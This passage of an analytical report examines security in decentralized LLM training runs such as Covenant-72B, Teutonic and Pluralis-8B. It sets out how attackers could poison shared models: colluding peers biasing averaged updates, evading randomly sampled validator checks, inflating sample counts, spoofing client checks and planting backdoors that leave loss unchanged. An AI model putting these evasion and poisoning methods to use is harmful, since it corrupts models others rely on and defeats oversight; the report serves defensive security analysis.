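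Exact checks also rule out useful variation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* points out that a peer may produce a better update by deviating from its instructions, for example by training on more data than the operator asked for. Verde would treat that peer as a cheater. Covenant-72B's validator instead scored updates mainly by how much they improved the model. This gave peers more freedom, but the validator could not verify how they had produced their updates.

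## Covenant-72B: open submissions selected by a validator

Covenant-72B is the largest documented run in which peers who needed no approval trained the model itself. The startup Covenant AI ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network of "subnets" that each reward participants with tokens for a particular kind of computing work. A validator scored peers' updates and decided which to use.

The run began on September 12, 2025, and took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or about three months. Lidin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026.

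### Open submission, limited places

According to *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report from Covenant AI, a peer could join without anyone's approval by creating an online storage folder and posting the folder's location and a read key on the blockchain.

At least 70 peer identities contributed to the model over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one party can hold several identities, so there may have been fewer independent contributors.

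On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. Covenant AI kept more peers active than it needed so that a spare could replace any peer that dropped out. An unselected update may have come from a spare peer, arrived late, failed a check or been of low quality, so non-selection doesn't mean the validator detected an attack. Lidin and colleagues don't break the rejections down by cause, so the figures can't show how many peers tried to cheat.

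Still, too few peers participated to process the planned amount of text in time, so Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule around the middle of the run.

### SparseLoCo and time spent training

The peers used SparseLoCo, an optimizer that combines DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with heavy compression. In each round, a peer calculates

sent update = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

new e = βe + Δ − sent update

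Here Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, and e holds what the peer left out of earlier updates. Top-k keeps the largest values in each block, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. With β at 0.95, old leftovers shrink by 5% per round. Changes to a parameter that are too small to send in any one round can still build up in e until they are large enough for Top-k to keep.

These leftovers make an update harder to audit. To reproduce it exactly, a checker would need the peer's starting model, its data for the round and everything it had carried over from earlier rounds.

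Lidin and colleagues report a compute utilization of 94.5%, which is the share of time that peers spent training rather than exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1 reached 82.1% with a model about a seventh of the size. But the 94.5% includes time spent on rejected work. If all active peers did the same amount of work, only about 65% of their time went into updates that changed the model.

The connections were also probably faster than the paper suggests. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes. At the stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second, sending it would take 145 seconds, about twice the 70 seconds reported for the whole exchange. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than each peer. Every peer also had to download up to 40 gigabytes per round, so these were not typical home connections.

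### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant AI called its selection system Gauntlet and had used an earlier version to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes that run in more detail. The settings below come from that run. Covenant-72B used the same main steps, with some changes.

A round starts with fast checks on many peers. The validator confirms that each update arrived within a short window and has the right format. Each peer also sends two parameters from each part of its model, which the validator compares with its own copy to estimate how many steps the peer is out of sync. A peer that is more than three steps out fails the check. Each failed check cuts a component of the peer's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce that component to 24% of its original value.

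The validator then tests a few randomly chosen peers more thoroughly. It applies each one's update to the current model on its own and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of text D:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ is the current model, and β is a step size, unrelated to the β in SparseLoCo. A positive score means the update helped. The validator uses a smaller step than in training because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of many, and a full step could raise the loss even if the peer worked honestly.

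This test alone would reward a peer for copying someone else's good update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own text for the round and calculates the score twice, once on a sample of that text and once on random text. Training on a passage should improve the model's predictions for that passage more than for others. The validator keeps a running average of which score was higher:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

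The sign is 1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text, and γ controls how slowly the average changes. An honest peer's μ should rise above zero. A copier's μ should stay near zero, since the update it copied came from training on another peer's text.

Loss scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a peer that doesn't change its behavior. The ranking of peers within a round is more stable, so Gauntlet feeds these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. It works somewhat like a chess rating, in that a peer that repeatedly beats others moves up and one poor result doesn't erase its history. The final score is

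PeerScore = μ × OpenSkill rating

In Templar-1B, the validator selected the 15 peers with the highest scores and gave their updates equal weight. For Covenant-72B, it selected up to 20, scaled their updates relative to the median size and averaged them.

The scores also determine pay. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result before dividing up the reward, so a peer twice as far above the bottom earns four times as much. Squaring is meant to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones. This discourages people from splitting their GPUs among many accounts to earn more, but an attacker who wants influence may accept lower pay.

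### A model at the level of 2023

Covenant-72B did much better than the earlier decentralized runs and about as well as two models trained in data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
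| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported that Covenant-72B was trained on roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. Covenant AI estimated the total from the number of peers and the recommended settings, because peers sent only pseudo-gradients and could process more text than the standard software did.

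The run trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half as much as Llama 2 70B and about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model matched Llama 2 with this amount of compute, which suggests that neither the compression nor the open submissions seriously harmed its general ability.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralized training, because the models were also trained on different text. For about the last 1% of training, Covenant AI switched to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and math. This raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, which gave it the lead on that test.

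Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, 32 months before the Covenant report, so this level of performance was already old. The run shows that unapproved peers can train a useful model of this size, but it doesn't show whether the same approach could produce one close to the most capable models of its time.

### No attacker in the tests

Neither paper on Gauntlet gives a fraction of attackers below which the model is safe, or describes an experiment in which someone attacked the system.

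*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* includes a simulation with three peers. One trained normally, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The peer that processed more text soon had the highest rating, and the one with the outdated model had the lowest. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can reward extra work and detect a common fault, but it is little evidence about how Gauntlet handles a peer that does real work and hides something harmful in it.

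The paper also reports that giving every update equal size "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in practice. It doesn't say how many such peers there were, what they sent or how much damage they did before the change.

The Covenant-72B paper's section on Byzantine faults describes two remaining risks. The scoring may fail to detect some malicious behavior, and a peer may get one harmful update through before its score falls. Scaling addresses the simplest version of the second risk, an enormous update, but not a harmful update of normal size.

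The random testing leaves room for such an update. In Templar-1B, the validator could run the loss test on only five peers per round. With 24 active peers, each would go untested in about 79% of rounds. An attacker could earn a high rating through honest work, then send a harmful update that would probably still be included. Repeating this would become risky, because a few bad results would lower the attacker's rating. Lidin and colleagues don't report how many peers the validator tested per round in the larger run.

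Gauntlet also tests each update separately, while the model receives their average. Several peers could in principle send updates that look harmless individually but do more damage when averaged.

### What five colluding peers could do

A simple calculation shows how much influence a colluding group could have if the validator selected its updates. Suppose the validator accepts 20 updates of equal length, and five come from colluders whose updates point in exactly the same direction. The other 15 come from honest participants who trained on different text, so the directions of their updates only partly align.

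Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each pair of honest updates has a cosine of 0.1 and every update has length 1, the two groups contribute the following to the average:

honest peers: √(15 + 15 × 14 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.30

colluders: 5 / 20 = 0.25

A quarter of the peers would therefore push almost as hard as the other three quarters combined. If the colluders' direction were at right angles to the honest one, they would turn the combined update by about 40 degrees. Six colluders would push harder than 14 honest peers, by 0.30 to 0.28.

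The honest contribution also includes random error that changes each round. If the updates agree only because they share a direction, the shared part amounts to 0.24 and the rest is noise. Even five colluding peers that repeat the same push every round would then have slightly more lasting influence than the honest majority. Small, persistent shifts get past robust aggregation through the same weakness.

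The result depends heavily on the cosine, which Lidin and colleagues don't report. If the cosine were 0.3, the honest push would be 0.44, well above the colluders' 0.25, but if it were zero, the honest push would be only 0.19.

The colluders must also pass the scoring, because five updates that did nothing to reduce the loss would soon drop in the ranking. A more realistic attacker would combine useful training with the harmful push. If each update contained equal amounts of both, at right angles, the harmful part of the average would fall from 0.25 to 0.18, which is still considerable. A backdoor may not need to change the loss on ordinary text at all. Nobody has tested whether such updates could keep a high enough rating to stay in the run.

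### What the places would cost

A competitor estimates that a peer with the required eight B200 GPUs costs about $50 an hour. At that price, 11 of the 20 places, a majority, would cost $550 an hour, or about $1.2 million over three months. Six places would cost $300 an hour, or about $650,000 over the same period. These figures exclude rewards, and colluders whose updates passed the scoring would earn tokens like everyone else, which could cover some or all of the expense.

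Attackers would need more than money to secure places. An average of three places were empty in each round, and to take more than that, attackers would have to outrank honest peers. They could do so by processing more text, which would cost more.

However, attackers might not need separate hardware for every account. The assigned-text test checks only whether an update helps more on the peer's own text than on random text. Someone with three accounts could train a single update on all three sets of assigned text and submit a slightly different version from each account. Each version should pass, although by a smaller margin than an honest update. The validator also looked for signs of copying, which might catch this, but neither paper tests this case. If the method worked, an attacker could hold several places for $50 an hour.

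Honest peers were not necessarily making much money either. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that token prices and the cost of B200s left them little room to optimize, and that performance no longer improved as it had in smaller runs. Low rewards can also weaken security, because if honest peers leave, the same number of attackers makes up a larger fraction of the run.

### The parties the run had to trust

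The paper's title says that Covenant AI trained the model with "trustless peers". Peers did not have to trust one another, but the run relied on several other parties:

| Party | What it controlled | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading validator | The list of selected peers and the saved copies of the model | It could favor its own peers or give newcomers an altered model |
| Bittensor | Registration, public records and payment | It could stop paying, or change the rules |
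| Cloudflare | Storage and delivery of every update | An outage could stop the exchange |
| Covenant AI | The software, training data and settings | It could steer the run or release a different model |

Bittensor has multiple validators, which stake their own tokens and agree on rewards through a consensus protocol. For simplicity, Gauntlet took the list of selected peers and the saved model only from the validator with the largest stake. The stake gives that validator something to lose if it cheats, but doesn't guarantee honesty, particularly if someone outside the network would pay it more than it stands to lose for a compromised model.

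Public records provide some protection. Anyone could read the storage folders that held the updates, and existing peers had their own copies of the model, so they could in principle notice if the validator published a different one. But a peer that refused to follow the validator would fall out of sync with the validator's copy and lose its place.

The validator was also a practical weak point. Covenant AI reported that the validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, and that these failures could cause other peers to lose sync. An attacker who could crash the validator might disrupt the whole run without submitting any updates.

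Submitting pseudo-gradients was permissionless, but Covenant AI decided what to train and how to train it. It reduced the size of each update by about a third when progress slowed late in the run, and shortened the time allowed for training when peers found ways to work faster. It also produced the chat version of the model separately, after the open run had ended.

### The break with Bittensor

The partnership broke up one month after the report appeared, in a dispute over control of the network. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his accusations against Jacob Steeves, one of the network's co-founders. The two men had co-authored the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

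Bittensor presented its governance as shared among three people who jointly approved upgrades. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by:

- suspending token payments to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its subnet infrastructure obsolete without consultation
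- selling large amounts of tokens during disagreements to put economic pressure on the company

Steeves did not answer these claims in his first public response. He wrote that the departure would lead to subnets that could run without a leader. He also proposed making ownership of a subnet depend on how long its team locked up its tokens, so that investors would have warning if the owners planned to leave.

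Others in the Bittensor community blamed Dare. In the newsletter article *Breaking of the Covenant*, macrozack called the accusations unjustified and Steeves's response measured and constructive. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that within hours of the announcement, Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, for roughly $10.2 million. The Block reported that the token's price fell 15% in two hours before recovering slightly.

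Each side accused the other of having too much individual power. Dare said that one man could cut off a subnet's income. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's tokens because Dare still held its owner key and could drain the money they put in. Gauntlet was never designed to limit either power, so a validator that screens out bad updates may still be unable to protect a run from the people who control its funding.

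BlockEden.xyz reports that other participants restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from their open-source code, so the network did not depend entirely on the company. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. It is unclear what the company has done since.

### Teutonic replaces pooling with duels

Within four days of the announcement, Steeves had rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic. He argued that the old mechanism, which he said he had originally written, was too limited because it pushed everyone toward the same hardware and left few ways to improve. Covenant AI had noticed a similar problem and was already planning to turn more parts of its system into competitions.

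Teutonic no longer combines peers' updates. A participant downloads the best model so far, called the king, and tries to improve it using any hardware, data and training method that keeps the required architecture. The validator runs the king and the new model, called the challenger, on the same text and compares their losses. It repeatedly resamples the results to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. The challenger becomes the new king only if a cautious estimate of its improvement in loss exceeds 0.0015.

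dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the first full competition, which ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Of 2,163 duels, 203 produced a new king. The best of these models has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the name, and scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for the far larger Covenant-72B. It also did better on nine of the other ten tests, with HellaSwag the exception. Participants could choose any training data, and the developers don't say whether it overlapped with the test questions, so part of the advantage may come from the data rather than the competition.

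This design removes the collusion problem because there is no average for a group of attackers to distort. It also makes simple sabotage difficult, since a damaged model would lose its duel. But the winner determines every parameter. In Covenant-72B, a single selected peer had about a twentieth of the influence on one small update. In Teutonic, an attacker who trained a slightly better model with a backdoor could install the whole model at once, and the backdoor would remain until later training happened to remove it.

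A complete model is easier to examine than a compressed pseudo-gradient, and the validator could spend longer testing it before it replaces the current model. But the duel measures only loss on ordinary text, and a backdoored model can do well on that test.

Competition also wastes more work than pooling does. More than 90% of the duels did not replace the king, so the training behind those challengers did not go into the model. Covenant-72B, by contrast, used about 69% of the updates it received.

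Steeves had set a much larger goal of one trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the subnet planned to attempt it in May 2026. The model released that summer was less than a hundredth of that size. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the starting point for another competition, an untrained model that has about 110 billion parameters and uses about 7.3 billion of them for each token. Teutonic has no fixed hardware requirement, but the parameters take up 220 gigabytes, so a challenger would need several data-center GPUs just to hold the model in memory.

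## Pluralis-8B: open applications through a central gatekeeper

Pluralis Research built its Agora system for machines too small to join Covenant-72B, which expected eight data-center GPUs from each peer. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, it used Agora to train the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Avraham and colleagues report that 176 operators contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, each with one GPU and more than half with consumer cards. The run took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

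Training was fairly efficient for a network spread across the internet, processing about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the advertised speed of the GPUs, that was 63% of what a data-center cluster achieves with a model of similar size. The loss stayed slightly above that of a centralized comparison run, which covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. But many contributors probably weren't using home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming PC, and 22% of the machines had an L40S, a data-center card.

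Anyone could apply to join the Pluralis-8B run, which Avraham and colleagues call permissionless. They also write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Outside participants could do only one of the jobs in the run, and Pluralis did the rest itself.

### How text passes through the seven stages

Pluralis divided the model's 32 blocks of layers into seven stages. The first stage has six blocks and turns tokens into numbers. The five middle stages have four blocks each. The last has six blocks, makes the predictions and calculates the loss. Each machine that holds a copy of a stage is a worker. Other machines, called trainers, hold no part of the model and need no GPU, but they direct all the traffic:

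1. A trainer sends a piece of text to a worker in the first stage, which returns activations.
2. The trainer forwards these to a worker in the next stage and continues until the last stage has calculated the loss. It gives more work to faster workers and skips any that don't respond.
3. It then goes back through the same workers in reverse order. Each one receives its original input again, along with the gradient from the stage after it.
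4. The worker repeats its calculation, works out how its own parameters should change and returns a gradient for the stage before it.

About 745 trainers ran at once to keep the workers busy. Contributors could join only as workers in the middle stages, so Pluralis evidently ran the trainers too.

A trainer has to use the same workers for the forward and backward passes because the copies of a stage differ slightly. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, letting trainers pick new workers for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, even though all the workers were honest and their gradients were only slightly mismatched.

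### How Pluralis averaged the copies

Each worker corrects its own copy once its stage has processed 2,048 sequences of text, which took about 50 seconds. To keep the copies from drifting apart, the workers in a stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. They therefore average any given parameter once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours:

average = Σ wⱼθⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here θⱼ is worker j's value for the parameter, and wⱼ is the number of sequences that worker has processed since the last round. Contributors only supplied values, while machines owned by Pluralis, called reducers, did this calculation and told each worker how far to adjust its value. Avraham and colleagues explain that Pluralis ran the reducers itself for reliability, because if a reducer disappeared mid-round, every worker would miss that reducer's portion of the average.

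The formula is a weighted mean, so it is as unsafe as a plain average. Each worker also supplies its own count, wⱼ, and Avraham and colleagues describe no check on it. An attacker could inflate its count to outweigh everyone else in the stage while sending values of ordinary size.

Agora could use a safer rule more easily than INTELLECT-1 could. INTELLECT-1's peers mostly received running totals, but Agora's reducers receive each worker's values separately, so they could take a median or clip outliers, though small, repeated shifts could still get through. A contributor sent about 180 megabytes per round, divided among four reducers. With 16 workers in a stage, each reducer would have to hold around 0.7 gigabytes to compare them. Pluralis also measured how far its own copies drifted between rounds, which an operator would need to know to decide which values are suspicious.

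### What the Authorizer controls

Every machine had to apply to the Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis ran. It could check four things:

- whether the machine had enough memory and a fast enough connection (contributors needed 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 200 megabits per second)
- whether it was running an unmodified copy of the client, the program that contributors install
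- whether other machines could reach it
- which account it belonged to, so that Pluralis could bar a machine or everyone using that account

The Authorizer then assigned the machine to whichever stage needed help and gave it a signed credential. Workers checked one another's credentials without contacting the Authorizer each time. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a machine by not renewing its credential. Pluralis could also change the admission requirements during the run.

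None of this required contributors to prove their real identities, and Avraham and colleagues write that many remain unknown to them. Someone could presumably have opened several accounts. The Authorizer's control over stage assignments would have made it harder, but not impossible, to get those accounts into the same stage.

| Role | Who held it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8 Pluralis machines | Needs stable, fast computers |
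| Each middle stage | 4 Pluralis machines and about 12 contributors | Open to applicants |
| Last stage | 16 Pluralis machines | Needs stable, fast computers |
| Averaging | Pluralis machines | A contributor that left could disrupt the round |
| Admission and stage assignment | The Authorizer | Keeps out weak or hostile machines and balances the stages |

The middle stages, which included 20 Pluralis machines, had about 70% of the run's computing power. Contributors therefore did much of the work, but all text entering the model and all predictions leaving it passed through Pluralis machines.

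Pluralis closed the first and last stages mostly for reliability, but there is also a security reason. *SENTINEL*, which several of the same researchers wrote, assumes that both stages are honest because they handle users' data and calculate the loss. Pluralis may eventually open the first stage. A change to the model's design made that stage about as light as a middle one, so Avraham and colleagues suggest that contributors could run it.

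### Why software on a stranger's computer is hard to vouch for

The check on the client is meant to keep out altered programs that would corrupt gradients or poison the shared model. Avraham and colleagues don't explain how it works, but any check that relies only on software is vulnerable because its evidence comes from a computer the contributor controls.

If the Authorizer requires a hash of the client's files, an attacker can calculate the correct hash from an untouched copy and then run an altered one. Even if the genuine client is running, the computer's owner can change the numbers in its memory or replace the program after admission. The credential doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that a machine holds a certain cryptographic key, which an altered client can also use.

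Node-0, an earlier Pluralis run, also checked the client's code. Snewin called that check "a weak form of verification" and wrote that Pluralis should eventually add Byzantine-tolerant optimization and verification at each stage, or something similar. A certificate from secure hardware would be harder to forge, but Avraham and colleagues do not mention requiring one. They acknowledge that once a machine has joined, the operator has no direct way to confirm that it is "doing the work it was admitted to do".

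### No screening of the values contributors sent

A check on the values themselves would work no matter what software a contributor was running. Avraham and colleagues describe several ways of monitoring workers, but none of them tests whether the activations, gradients or parameters that a worker sends are correct:

- Reducers exclude a worker that sends its parameters too late.
- A worker shuts itself down if its gradients contain invalid values or if it fails two of three averaging rounds. An attacker could simply delete this rule from the client.
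- A separate program, the Health Monitor, confirms that each worker has permission to take part and is in its assigned stage.
- Alerts warn Pluralis about exploding gradients or a diverging loss. Workers report their own gradient statistics, so an attacker could falsify them.

The loss is harder to falsify because Pluralis's own machines calculate it, but a normal loss doesn't rule out a backdoor.

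New workers also go through a waiting period that resembles BTARD's probation. For 400 steps, a worker receives averaged parameters but does no training. For another 100, it processes real text, but its own parameters have no weight in the average. Together these phases take about seven hours. They are meant to bring the worker's outdated copy of the stage up to date. Nobody checks the worker's calculations, so an attacker would only have to wait. Its false activations could reach other stages before the waiting period ended, as soon as it began processing text.

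Two months before the run, Pluralis had published a possible defense, *SENTINEL*, designed to have trainers do the checking. Pluralis-8B met several of the method's conditions. Pluralis held the first and last stages, and it ran every worker itself for the first 5,000 steps, so the method could have used that period to establish a baseline of normal values from honest workers. But Avraham and colleagues don't mention using *SENTINEL*.

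Adding *SENTINEL* might not have been simple. The method assumes that all copies of a stage have the same parameters, but Agora's copies drift apart between averaging rounds, which could make honest workers look more unusual. Each of the 745 trainers also handled only about three sequences per step, so a trainer working alone would have little data to learn the normal range from. Contributors made up about three-quarters of each middle stage, so Pluralis could not guarantee the honest majority that the method needs. *SENTINEL* also does not cover attacks on the averaging of copies, so Pluralis would have needed a separate defense against them.

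### Tests of failing machines and of malicious ones

Pluralis tested whether Agora could cope with machine failures, first using simple stand-in models that exchanged as much data as the real one. When the team shut down up to five contributors in the middle of an averaging round, more than 90% of the data still got through. Shutting down four of the workers that were doing the averaging disrupted the current round, but the next rounds worked normally.

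They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model while making some workers freeze or quit during averaging. In some phases, this happened every round. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed a round, and sped up again once the faulty workers were gone. This result led to the rule that a worker shuts itself down after two failures in three rounds.

The public run was a harder test, with machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

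In all the deliberate tests, the faulty machines either sent nothing or stopped partway through. Avraham and colleagues describe no test in which a machine sent false values on time, so the results are not evidence that the system tolerates dishonest workers. If one of 16 workers sends nothing, the reducers average the other 15, and the result barely changes. If that worker instead sends a value that is too high by 1,000, and all the workers have equal weight, the average rises by 62.5.

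*SENTINEL*'s experiments did include malicious workers. One used 128 workers and 32 trainers on SWARM, an earlier system that Agora resembles, with 37.5% of the workers in most stages malicious. The attacks disrupted training only when the defense was off. The model was small, though, at 0.6 billion parameters.

Nobody knows whether anyone attacked the public run. Avraham and colleagues mention a public ranking of contributors but no payment, so contributors had less reason to fake work than they would in a network that pays in tokens.

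### Who got in

Far more people wanted to take part than Pluralis had room for. During the run, 612 clients, counted by IP address, made 3.3 million requests to join. Rejected clients usually kept trying, so although the Authorizer rejected 99.98% of requests, it eventually admitted 208 clients, or 34%. Half of those got in within 5.8 hours, while the slowest tenth waited two days or more.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected requests |
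|---|---|
| The run was full | 89% |
| The request was malformed | 10.5% |
| Outdated or modified client, unreachable machine, invalid access token or other cause | Under 0.5% |

Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time and reached that number within two days of opening it. Avraham and colleagues explain that they kept the groups small because more copies of a stage mean more communication, more failed averaging rounds and more drift. They declined to add machines even to the last stage, which was holding up the whole pipeline, because the extra copies might have drifted apart and slowed learning. Pluralis had also seen problems in a larger run, Node-0. Snewin reports that more than 1,700 GPUs took part and that workers sometimes managed to average with only 10% of their peers.

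A lack of capacity therefore seems to have kept out many more applicants than the security checks did. The rejection figures are weaker evidence of how many attackers there were. Half a percent of the rejections would be more than 16,000 requests, but a few persistent clients could have sent them all, and Avraham and colleagues don't say how many came from modified clients. If the Authorizer looked for a free place before checking for modifications, it would have recorded a modified client as a capacity rejection whenever the run was full. A client that successfully disguised its changes would not appear among the rejections.

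The figures also cover only the role that Pluralis opened to applicants. Nobody could apply to run the last stage or average the copies, so the figures include no rejections for those jobs. Better defenses might not have raised the limit of 60, but without them it would be risky to let strangers do the averaging, even if their machines were perfectly reliable.

### Weights that no participant can extract

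Pluralis calls its approach Protocol Learning. Machines cooperate through a fixed set of rules, and each holds only part of the model. The aim is partly economic. If nobody can get a full copy of the finished model, users have to pay the network to run it, and the network can share the income with contributors. Payment would also give contributors a reason to fake their work, so checking it would matter more.

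Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights (the model's parameters). In Pluralis-8B, this was true of contributors, but Pluralis itself had the full weights because it ran machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of the stages. A contributor could not get the first or last stage by joining, but might have collected the five middle ones by leaving and rejoining. Rejoining would not have looked suspicious, since 106 of the 208 admitted clients did it at least once.

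Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to make such a collection useless. Suppose one stage ends with a table of weights V, and the next begins with a table U. The network picks a random matrix M that has an inverse and changes both tables:

(V M)(M⁻¹ U) = V U

M and its inverse cancel out, so the model's output stays the same. Both workers then delete M, and the network regularly repeats the process with new matrices. After a few changes, a copy of one stage taken on Monday no longer works with a copy of the next stage taken on Tuesday.

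Workers see the matrices used while they are present, so an attacker can still match parts that are only one change apart. It can therefore assemble the model if it visits every stage within three consecutive periods. For S stages with R copies each, the chance of doing this at some point during n periods is roughly

(n − 2)(3pR)ˢ

where p is the share of available machines that the attacker owns. With 1% of the machines, ten stages, five copies of each and 1,000 periods, this is about six in a million. Without the random changes, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. But the protection is much weaker in stages with many copies, because the attacker has more chances to land in each one. With 50 copies per stage, the exact version of the calculation gives about an 8% chance in every three-period window, so the attacker would soon have the whole model. The calculation assumes that the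 network keeps reassigning machines at random. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine in one stage instead, which would make collecting the parts harder.

In tests, 10,000 changes raised the perplexity of two small language models by less than 0.01. When mismatched parts of a 1-billion-parameter model were stitched together, the result performed about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. This figure applies to the attack that was tried, and someone may find one that needs less computing.

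All of these experiments simulated the network on one machine. Avraham and colleagues present the method as an extension of Protocol Learning and don't say that Pluralis-8B used it. The Pluralis-8B run used the AdamW optimizer, while Long and colleagues tested training with Muon, which works correctly when the weights change in this way.

The method also depends on solving the Byzantine problem first. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that the network already verifies their activations, but Agora did not verify activations.

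### What this would mean for outside inspection

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method would prevent people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. Outsiders could still send the model questions through the network and study its answers, but not run it privately, examine its internal activations or retrain it to find out what it could be made to do, so backdoors would be especially hard to find.

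The paper warns that the method could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". As safeguards, it suggests that a diverse group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and keep public records of its behavior. These safeguards rely on people who earn money from the model to report its problems and restrict its use.

Inspection would still be possible with the help of one participant in each stage, because parts taken at the same moment fit together. For Pluralis-8B, help from Pluralis alone would have been enough.

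## Whether security is what keeps participation restricted

Operators of every large decentralized run have limited who could join, what participants could do, or how many could take part at once. Fear of dishonest peers explains some of these limits, but operators have more often documented other reasons, and several let strangers in before they had a tested defense. Orion-100B and CrowdGPT, both from 2026, are at opposite ends of this range.

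### Orion-100B: rented machines after a failed open launch

The startup Macrocosmos developed IOTA, the pipeline system that pays peers for training work. In June 2025, it opened IOTA to anyone and set out to train a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. In *Orion-100B* (2026), Cruz attributes the system's almost immediate collapse to both overload and "adversarial attacks". He doesn't describe the attacks or say whether overload alone would have caused the collapse. Even so, Macrocosmos is unusual in blaming attackers for a failed run.

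Macrocosmos scaled back to a test model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran more than 700 controlled experiments between August 2025 and April 2026. It then trained Orion-100B on 48 A100 GPUs rented in five US data centers. The model was split into 16 stages, with three copies of each. Macrocosmos stopped because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At the $1.25 per GPU-hour that Cruz gives, those two days would have cost roughly $2,900.

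The run showed that a pipeline of this size can work over the internet, at about 65% of data-center speed on average. Macrocosmos supplied every machine, so the run did not test whether the pipeline can work with machines from untrusted peers. Cruz plans to introduce mixed hardware first, then interruptible rentals, then contributions from untrusted peers, and finally consumer machines.

Cruz describes no check for false work in Orion-100B, which had little need of one. An open version could draw on the defenses that Quinque and colleagues designed for IOTA. Besides having validators rerun some of a peer's work, they assign two peers to average each slice of a stage's parameters. If k of the N peers in a stage drop out, the share of slices that nobody averages is

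k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With 17 of 50 peers gone, this comes to 11%. Quinque and colleagues expect training to continue normally with about 90% of the parameters averaged, so they say the method tolerates failure rates of up to 35%.

That figure doesn't apply to attackers. If the same 17 peers colluded, they would hold both copies of 11% of the slices and could return any matching values. Quinque and colleagues argue that peers can't collude because each one knows only its own assignments, but colluders could tell each other their assignments. The duplication checks only the averaging, so it also wouldn't catch a peer that submitted bad parameters to be averaged.

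Another proposed defense, CLASP, would record which peers handled each piece of text and flag those whose text tended to have a high loss. Quinque and colleagues tried it in a simplified simulation with 25 peers and left it out of IOTA's first release. CLASP assumes that attackers in different stages don't coordinate, and it would miss a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. In Orion's small groups, two attackers in the same stage would also outnumber the one honest peer.

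### CrowdGPT: open training with no described check

CrowdGPT is a community project from December 2026. *Crowd-v1*, the description published with its first model, invites participants to download a client and a set of random starting parameters, then train the model together. It mentions no approval step or minimum hardware. The model has about 658 million parameters, a thirteenth as many as Pluralis-8B, so a single consumer GPU could probably train it.

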